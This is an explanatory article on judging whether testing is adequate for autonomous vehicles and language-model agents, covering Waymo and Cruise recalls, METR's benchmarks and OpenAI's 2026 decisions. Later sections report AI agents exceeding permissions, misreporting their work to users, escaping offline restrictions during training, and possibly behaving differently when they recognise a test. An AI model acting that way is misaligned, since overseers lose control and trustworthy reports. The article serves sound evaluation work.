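A monitor that detects 99% of entries is no better than one that detects 95% if its stops go wrong five times as often, so detection and stopping need separate tests. Supporting 95% detection with 95% confidence takes 59 entries without a miss, and supporting 99% detection at the same confidence takes 299. Showing that at most 1% of stops go wrong takes another 299 safe stops. Testers could collect the entries with a human-driven lorry that carries the monitor, and make most of the stops on a closed track.

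False alarms also add risk. If the monitor stops the vehicle unnecessarily on 1% of the other 980 trips, that is about 10 stops. If 5% of those stops go wrong, they add another 0.5 failures per 1,000 trips. People are also tempted to switch off a monitor that often stops the vehicle for no visible reason.

A monitor lets testers explore dangerous conditions more boldly, a benefit listed in the Department of Defense's guidebook. But if they make all 1,000 live trips with the monitor running, the results apply to the vehicle and monitor together. They should log every intervention, because a trip on which the monitor had to intervene is evidence against the driving software.

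### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it ran her over and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a fallback manoeuvre to pull over out of traffic. The taxi dragged her about 6 metres, reaching nearly 8 miles per hour, before stopping again.

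Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car can cause another crash. It was the wrong response with a person under the car, but the software had not detected her. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked her as a person.

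Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. Testers would have been more likely to find it if they had started with the fallback and checked what the car does immediately after each kind of collision, including those that leave someone on the ground.

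A fallback usually begins after something has gone wrong, so successful ordinary trips are poor evidence that it works. The supply vehicle's testers could place a dummy beside or under the vehicle, block a sensor, or start with two wheels off the track. They might conclude that after any unexplained contact, the vehicle should stay where it is until someone has checked it. That rule would be dangerous on a railway crossing, so they also need to know where on the network the vehicle can't safely stay still.

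### Fielding the least risky capability first

Porter and colleagues propose "graded autonomy with limited capability fielding" for systems that are too dangerous to test realistically and too difficult to simulate convincingly. They compare it to the training of doctors. A new hospital doctor performs low-risk tasks under supervision and may have to say what they would do in riskier cases. As the doctor shows competence, the supervisor allows harder tasks and watches less closely.

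Porter and colleagues give the example of an autonomous fighter aircraft that testers first certify only for reconnaissance. While it flies those missions, it records what it would have done if allowed to make electronic attacks on equipment. If evaluators find these choices good enough, they might approve such attacks, provided a person authorises each one. The aircraft has the more dangerous capability from the start and only lacks permission to use it, unlike the common practice of fielding a basic product and building the rest later.

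The supply vehicle could progress in a similar way:

| Stage | What the vehicle does itself | Supervision | What it only records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daytime trips on paved roads and gravel | Driver on board | Its choices at night and in snow, while the driver drives |
| 2 | The same trips | Remote | Its choices at night and in snow, on human-driven trips |
| 3 | Night trips as well | Driver on board at night | Its choices in snow, while a person drives |

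In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends a related method, task-based certification, which approves a system only for specific tasks. The department warns that judgements of complex decisions can be partly subjective. Planners can reduce this subjectivity by writing down what the vehicle must achieve at each stage before that stage begins.

The human supervisor may also fail. Porter and colleagues accept a human operator in place of an automatic monitor, but only for tasks that a person can meaningfully oversee. A driver who has watched the vehicle steer correctly for three hours may not react in the second or two before it leaves the track. The safety operator in the Uber crash was looking at a phone.

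#### What shadow decisions can show

Shadow decisions, which a system records but does not carry out, are good evidence about perception. For example, while a person drives a lorry through snow, the software can run alongside, and testers can compare when each pedestrian came into view with when the software detected them. Testers can also run a new monitor in shadow and count its false alarms without causing unnecessary stops.

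Shadow decisions are much weaker evidence about driving, because the vehicle doesn't act on them. Suppose the software steers slightly too far left, enough to shift a lorry 5 cm each second. The human driver keeps the lorry in the middle of the track, so the software makes every decision from a good position and the log contains only tiny disagreements. If the software were in control and failed to correct itself, the lorry would be a metre off course after 20 seconds. The log also doesn't show how other people would react to the software's driving, since a walker responds to what the human driver does.

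Where the driver and the software disagree, someone has to judge which was right, because a driver who braked when the software would not have may just have been cautious. If reviewers find no dangerous choice in 300 shadow trips through snow without a signal, then by the rule of three the software would make a dangerous choice on at most about 1% of such trips, as long as a person keeps correcting the vehicle's course. Testers still need trips with the vehicle in control to learn what happens without those corrections.

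The data also cover only the conditions in which someone drives. A vehicle permitted to run only on dry days will record nothing about snow, however many trips it makes. To collect data on snow, the planners need to put the software in the human-driven lorries that take over in winter.

Porter and colleagues say that systems have to record these data themselves, because people can't write down enough and their descriptions are too coarse. For example, "light snow" may cover many situations that the software treats differently. The records also need protection. An adversary who can read them may be able to partly reconstruct how the system works, and one who can alter them could corrupt later training or evaluation.

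### What recalls reveal about learning from use

Once a system is in service, ordinary trips can expose gaps that nobody listed. In the United States, carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the public can see how some of these gaps were found.

Waymo's cars had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused no problem with stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, and Waymo had updated all 3,067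 affected vehicles by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after field reports had led to fixes. Waymo considered the fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Tests of the software alone would not have revealed this weakness in remote assistance.

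In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. A complete fix should have left almost no incidents, but this majority doesn't show that the update was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the updated software had been in use for about a year. A fair comparison would divide the incidents in each period by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

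Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how hard it is to decide when to lift a limit. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

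On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company shows it has corrected the problem. By 20 November, Waymo had stopped freeway service across the country and issued two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

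These failures are compatible with a low overall injury rate, but they suggest that Waymo described the gap too narrowly. Missing a sign on a ramp and driving between cones are different errors, but both put a car among construction workers. If a gap register had a single entry for "active roadworks on freeways", the limit would stay in place until testers had covered the various ways a car can enter such a zone. Showing that a car wrongly enters at most 1 in 1,000 of the zones it meets would take 2,995 encounters without an error. Waymo could gather these encounters with a person behind the wheel, as in the freeway testing it has said it will continue.

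### Changes that should reopen the judgement

The school-bus fault occurred because a change to one part of the software altered the effect of another part. If testers had repeated only the prediction tests, they might have seen an improvement. Similarly, Porter and colleagues say that in graded autonomy, if engineers change one decision process, testers may have to retest the approved processes it affects.

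The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires programmes to plan for retesting before they field a system. Programme managers have to define the criteria that will trigger operational tests after fielding. The test strategy has to list the measures that testers will evaluate again as sensors, data feeds and threats change, and include a plan for monitoring changes to the design or environment. The manual leaves it to each programme to decide how large a change has to be. For the supply vehicle, planners might choose these triggers:

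| Change | What testers look at again |
|---|---|
| New driving software | Behaviour on whole trips, including functions that engineers didn't change |
| New or relocated sensor | Detection, shadow results and the monitor's boundary |
| New route, season or type of load | Exposure estimates and the list of factors |
| Enemy jamming | Every gap that involves the satellite signal |
| More overrides or monitor stops than expected | The limit and the estimates behind it |
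| Dangerous failure in an accepted gap | The decision to accept it |

Planners should set numerical values for these triggers in advance. They expect snow without a signal on 20 of every 1,000 trips. If that estimate were right and trips were independent, the probability of 32 or more such trips in 1,000 would be below 1%, so a count of 32 is a reasonable trigger for reviewing the estimate. However, snow comes in spells, so one bad month could reach that count without any lasting change.

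Planners also need to decide what the vehicle does while testers investigate. The Department of Defense tells its test organisations to support automated alerts, ways to disengage a system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version can remove a new fault quickly, but it brings back any old faults that the update fixed. Planners can return to an earlier version safely only if they have kept its test results and operating limits along with its software.

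## Software agents whose operating conditions cannot be listed

The supply vehicle's planners could at least start from a table of six factors. Suppose the head of logistics wants to replace the human dispatcher with a software agent. The agent runs on a general-purpose language model, a neural network that can attempt almost any task people put into words. It reads messages from the outposts, checks the forecast and the fuel stocks, and decides whether to send the driverless vehicle or a human-driven lorry. The agent does not steer the vehicle, but it could send the vehicle out in snow on a route with poor reception, which the dispatch rule is meant to prevent.

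### Why there is no list to measure against

A coverage score needs a denominator, such as the supply vehicle's 135 pairs of conditions. Nobody can calculate such a number for the agent, partly because its tasks arrive in ordinary language. An outpost might write "Need fuel by Friday" or "The colonel says the snow rule doesn't apply today". Testers can sort such messages into types, but two messages of the same type may not test the same thing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes moving military units. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who picks one example of the type could easily pick the harmless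 one.

Tools make an agent's operating conditions even harder to list. An agent with ten tools can call them in 10^20 different sequences over 20 steps, not counting the different text it could write in each call. It also chooses some of its inputs by deciding which sources to consult. A web page or message it retrieves may contain a hidden instruction, which the model may follow, so testers can't tell whether an input is safe just by checking its format. The agent may also gain tools after testing.

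Each step an agent takes supplies the input for the next, so a small difference early in a task can change the rest of it. If the agent keeps notes from one week to the next, its behaviour can also change without any change to the software. A rule that calls for retesting after every software update would not trigger a retest in that case.

Testers can estimate a failure rate from a random sample of requests, without listing every possible condition. Suppose they randomly select 300 messages that the human dispatcher received last year, and the agent applies the snow rule correctly to all of them. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the agent would break the snow rule on at most about 1% of such messages. But the outposts wrote those messages to a person. Once they write to an agent, they may learn which phrases get a vehicle sent and use them more often, and the 1% bound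 would no longer apply.

### Declaring an operating space

The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI, including language models, so it doesn't help with such agents. It concentrates on supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), which it describes as having the most mature test procedures.

The department has bought such agents anyway. In June 2026, by then calling itself the Department of War, it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and ask what current test methods could do to fulfil it. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions,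 all of which agents weaken. Three are that testers can specify the system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections in advance. Three more are that repeated runs are comparable, that results stay valid until someone changes the system, and that its objective stays fixed. The last two are that tests of the parts are a guide to the whole, and that a human operator can supervise the system.

To replace the missing denominator, Richard and colleagues suggest adapting the operational design domain from automated driving. Testers declare an operating space, sample it in a structured way, and claim coverage only of what they declared. For the dispatch agent, they might declare this space:

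| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Request | routine delivery, urgent delivery, cancellation |
| Forecast | clear, snow, unavailable |
| Pressure to break the snow rule | none, from the outpost, from someone claiming to be the head of logistics |
| Notes from earlier tasks | none, accurate, out of date |

This gives 81 combinations and 54 pairs, and nine well-chosen runs can cover every pair. Nine runs would still test too little, because people can word an urgent request in endless ways. Testers would need to run each combination with many different messages and decide when the messages were varied enough.

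A declaration of operating conditions is more useful if something enforces it. If a separate program blocks every tool except four approved ones, testers can treat the list of tools as complete. Unusual requests are harder to block, because recognising one may require the same judgement that the testers are trying to test.

Richard and colleagues see two obstacles to using the idea for military command. Carmakers can state most road types, speeds and weather in advance, but a military operation is much harder to specify. An adversary can also look for any conditions the declaration omits.

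#### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe". They propose ten narrower claims that tests might support once the methods mature.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from the declared space |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the result looks right | Reviews of each step the agent took |
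| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Formal rules, with proofs where possible |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs with the same model, tools and starting memory |
| Testers can trace a change in behaviour to its cause | Logs, replays and runs with altered memory |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information in time | Tests of rollback and deletion |
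| Testers can measure and explain how a team of agents differs from its parts | The same scenarios with different team structures |
| Testers can observe and describe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Testers can trace a team's failure to its source | Faults introduced where one agent hands over to another |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring for changes in the team's behaviour |

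The claim about checking actions is the most practical for the dispatch agent. A short program could refuse any order that breaks the snow rule. The program would check only the order itself, so it wouldn't matter how many ways the agent could arrive at it. Testers could check the program with MC/DC, but the program would still depend on accurate forecasts. The method works only for goals that engineers can turn into precise rules, so it couldn't enforce a goal as vague as "treat the outposts fairly."

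The claim about unsafe plans is harder to support. The agent might correctly send a lorry after reading the forecast for the wrong day, and a tester who checked only the result would record a success. Reading every log would take too long, so researchers have tried using another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploring results and deciding which need human attention than to certifying a system.

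Teams of agents need to be tested together, because safe test results for each agent don't establish that the team is safe. In another experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers got unsafe results less than 3% of the time from each of two models alone, but 43% of the time from the two combined. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a military system, so the figures don't predict how often a command system would fail.

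To detect gradual changes, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as tested and occasionally giving it the same live requests as the agent in use. If the dispatch agent and its copy start to handle snow differently, the notes the dispatch agent has accumulated may have changed its behaviour. When nobody can produce the evidence for a claim, Richard and colleagues suggest assigning the remaining uncertainty an owner and an expiry condition.

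The paper is a better guide to what testers should look for than to what they can already show. Its account of how agents weaken test assumptions rests on inference from documents, not on tests of agents. Many of the methods it recommends come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in military command. It also leaves out the evidence needed to show that people can supervise an agent, which is a serious omission because officials often promise human oversight to make up for what tests can't show.

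### A measured gap in METR's tests

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has an unusually clear gap in its test coverage. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the suite METR used in spring 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR called time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

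With five tasks of similar length, testers can tell whether a model's time horizon is above or below that length only if the model solves all five or none. The 95% lower limit on its success rate for such tasks is 55% if it solves all five, and the upper limit is 45% if it fails all five. With any other result, the true rate could plausibly be on either side of 50%.

The estimates were already very uncertain below 16 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on its ability, and that Opus 4.6 had solved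 some of the hardest.

A test suite with few tasks longer than eight hours can still show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can do a day's work alone. If a model solves most of the eight-hour tasks, the company has enough evidence to introduce them. But the suite can't justify leaving out a safeguard on the grounds that the model is unable to do a week's work. The same suite could reasonably support that claim when models failed nearly every task longer than an hour, but it became inadequate as they improved.

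METR's tasks differ from real work in more than length. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can score every task automatically, that none involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. In real dispatch work, two outposts may compete for the same vehicle, and a wrong order can leave one of them without fuel. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses AI in its own research. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how well a model does in messier conditions, even for tasks of a length they cover well.

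METR later extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fill in part of the gap, but people have to judge such work, so testing it costs more and the judges may disagree.

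METR has also tried measuring an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human expert get the same improvement. Testers can raise the budget instead of creating longer and longer tasks, so they are less likely to run out of difficult tests. METR tested six models, but on only one project, which was to train a small language model as fast as possible with up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimated horizons from $0 to $3,300.

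### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. It might follow the rules more carefully, or it might break them because it treats nothing in the test as real. An earlier example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company fitted with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them.

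Suppose the dispatch agent follows the snow rule in all 1,000 of its test tasks. If those tasks represent real use, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 per 1,000. But if it recognised 900 of them as tests, and always follows the rule when it recognises a test, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the limit rises to about 30 per 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no evidence of how often it would break the rule in use, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help.

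Recognition is another condition that a test plan can omit, as the supply vehicle's planners omitted dust from their table. It is harder to find than dust because testers can't see it in the surroundings.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model attacked simulated targets outside its permitted scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, and it had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The results are still good evidence that the model doesn't reliably follow limits on its task, but weaker evidence of how often it would break them in real use, where the rate could be higher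 or lower than in the tests.

Testers could look for signs of recognition in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that it has. Similarly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Testers could also build tests from real requests and compare the results with closely monitored use. If the dispatch agent broke the rule once per 1,000 test tasks but ten times per 1,000 monitored ones, they would know that the tests were a poor guide to real use, but they would still need to rule out explanations other than test recognition, such as harder requests in real use. The agent might also recognise the monitoring.

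### How developers decided in 2026

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal test results. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. An overall score might have hidden the problem, because the persistence that helps an agent finish a task can also lead it to exceed its permissions.

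OpenAI could make this decision without complete coverage because tests that reveal deception can justify refusing a release. If the same tests had revealed no deception, they would have been much weaker grounds for going ahead.

Outsiders will find it harder to judge the limit OpenAI set. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't identify them. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show that the new model is worse, but not whether the predecessor's risk was acceptable. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI chose its limit before or after seeing the results.

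#### Decisions during training

Training an AI agent can put others at risk, as can a live test of the supply vehicle. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule applied to the September run, the monitor worked but the response was too slow. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's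 output within 35 seconds of a command, which would shorten the last step, though someone still has to give the command.

On 29 September, OpenAI published reinforcement learning guidelines that made safety cases a goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers can describe that context for a supply vehicle on a fixed network, but a general-purpose model may be used for almost anything.

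According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* in The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it was hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines, which covered training but not deployment, recommended tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

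By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and from there to public release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who accept the risk therefore run the company that would profit from the release, while much of the harm from a failure could fall on outsiders. An independent reviewer who could see the safety case would be a useful check, especially on claims about untested conditions.

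#### A threshold for requiring more evidence

OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing that all leading developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build models beyond an agreed level of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The required evidence would then grow with the system's abilities, which METR's experience suggests is necessary.

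The weak point is how to measure capability. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. A model could become much better at long tasks without reaching the threshold that would require its developer to produce new evidence, unless the other evaluations detected the improvement.

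## Judging and reporting whether the test was adequate

After the supply vehicle finishes its 1,000 live trips, the testers must state in writing whether the test was adequate, and someone must sign or challenge that statement. The testers should judge whether the test gave enough evidence for the decision separately from whether the vehicle performed well.

Readers can't tell how strong the evidence was from a verdict of "passed" or "failed" alone. If a vehicle makes only one trip in snow without a satellite signal and completes it, its result in those conditions is perfect, but the test is inadequate. Now suppose two of the first 100 trips, out of 1,000 planned, end in dangerous failures. A vehicle that exactly met its target would do this badly only about 0.5% of the time, so the test is already adequate to justify refusing the vehicle.

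### The adequacy report in US law

*Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads DOT&E, to write a report on each major defence programme after its operational test. In it, the Director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and a separate opinion on whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat.

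The Department of Defense can't make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production, the first small batches, until Congress has received the Director's report. Once Congress has the report, the department can buy the system even if the Director has called its test inadequate. If the department puts the system into use before that final decision, the Director must report as soon as practicable.

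The Director has more power before the test, when DOT&E can reject the plan. According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for the 2024 financial year, the office approved 24 test strategies or master plans and rejected one. Programmes may revise a weak plan before they submit it, so the single rejection doesn't show that the office was lenient.

Several rules protect the Director's opinion. Under the U.S. Code, the Director can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval and can see all the department's records that the work requires. Congress receives the report in the same form as the Secretary did, and the Secretary can add comments. The manufacturer's employees can't help conduct the operational test, except in roles they would also have in combat. An assessment based only on simulation doesn't count as the operational test that a programme must complete before full production.

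#### Wording a limitation

The person who signs needs to know what each limitation prevents them from concluding. "Bad weather limited the testing" is too vague to act on. METR's warning that its time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours is a better example, because it specifies which figure readers shouldn't trust and in what range.

Testers can't always be so precise. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, may not have known how much GPT-6 Astra's awareness of the simulation influenced the model's behaviour, but omitting the institute's caveat about this would have made the results look stronger than they were.

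For the supply vehicle, the testers could write: "We made no trips in snow without a satellite signal. We expect these conditions on 2% of trips and have no evidence that the failure rate in them is below 100%." From this, a reader can work out that the gap could add at most 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

### The 2025 cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for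 Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data.

The argument about speed has some merit. Soldiers who wait for a better weapon face a risk too, just as the outposts do when fuel arrives late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes. Amy Henninger, then the nominee for Director, told senators she wanted automation wherever possible but not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025).

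But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This is not a finding that a particular weapon had failed. A letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites GAO's finding that staff struggled for about two months without access to the institute's test data. According to the letter, the department had still not justified the reorganisation by May 2026.

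The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. The letter, citing GAO, gives a fall from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, or 76%. The table in GAO's appendix adds up to 89 positions before the cut, which makes the fall 66%. It also shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, for several reasons. Using the table's figures, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about 3 to nearly 6, then fell to about 4.

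Many new systems reach troops by a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which DOT&E's legal mandate doesn't explicitly include (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In February 2026, about 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list. A military buyer of an autonomous vehicle therefore may not get a statutory adequacy report.

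#### The reports disappear from public view

Henninger took office in March 2026. On 30 July, she restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses.

A list of untested conditions can help an attacker, but these reports had been public for years, so an adversary could already have copied them. The restriction mainly affects people without copies, including the engineers, journalists and taxpayers who want to know how testers judged earlier systems. The law also requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version with no controls on its distribution. The watchdog group POGO points to a second law that requires the department to post such reports on a public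 website.

At the end of August, readers still needed a military access card to read the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress had meanwhile required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. DOT&E was still legally required to judge whether testing was adequate, but it had fewer staff and fewer programmes to cover.

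### Assurance cases and the civil model

In automated driving, which has no equivalent of the Director, the developer usually argues that its vehicle is safe and others examine the argument. An assurance case sets out this argument as a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. Engineers often draw it as a tree in goal structuring notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

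For limited use of the supply vehicle, the smaller claims might be these:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of conditions is complete enough | Interviews with drivers and logs of 2,000 lorry trips | The vehicle stops for something that isn't on the list |
| Dangerous failures are rare in the permitted conditions | Live trips without a failure | Trips that the testers left out of the count |
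| The vehicle stays within those conditions | Trials of the dispatch rule on old forecasts | Dispatchers who override the rule |
| Someone will notice if any of this changes | Reports from drivers and people on the track | An accident that the owners learn about from the police |

The last column is a good place for a reviewer to start, because a developer who can't think of anything that would undermine a claim probably hasn't examined it closely.

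UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to make such a case. It gives long lists of topics that the developer has to address or give a reason for omitting, but it sets no pass mark for safety and no minimum test distance. On coverage, the developer has to define the operational design domain, argue that the evidence covers it, and explain what the vehicle does when it leaves that domain. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and well supported.

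Authorities can also audit the developer's safety management. Auditors ask who can stop a release, how the company handles incident reports, and which changes trigger new tests. Test results apply only to the version of the software tested, but an audit gives some reason to expect equal care with the next one. Before the fatal Uber crash, for example, an audit might have found that the company's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate. But a company with good procedures can still build a vehicle that fails in snow, so an audit can't replace the tests.

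#### The UN regulation

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine an audit with tests. In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which planned to vote on it in June. The draft combines an audit of safety management, a safety case, tests by the authorities, and reports on vehicles in service.

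Under the draft, the manufacturer describes the conditions in which the vehicle will drive and shows that it has considered normal traffic, critical situations and failures of the system itself. The authority then judges whether the scenarios are sufficient for those conditions. The draft sets no fixed percentage for coverage. This avoids the false precision of a rule such as "cover 95% of scenarios", but two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

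Someone who relies on an approval should check which version of the rules it was granted under and what use it covers. Countries choose which UN regulations to adopt, and the United States doesn't take part in the system of mutually recognised approvals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect appears.

### How developers decide in practice

Song and colleagues provide a rare account of how companies make these judgements. They interviewed nine specialists, including testers, engineers and managers, who had 2 to 12 years of experience in automated driving. The specialists worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Six of the nine companies had more than 10,000 employees, and one had ten or fewer.

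Each online interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered the person's test practices, acceptance criteria and difficulties. The researchers coded the transcripts without a list of themes prepared in advance, then grouped the codes. They found that practitioners decide whether testing is sufficient by combining four things:

- **Requirements.** One participant compared results with requirements that the company had set before the test campaign.
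- **Measures.** Two used performance and coverage figures to decide whether they needed more tests.
- **Benchmarks.** One treated predefined certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard.
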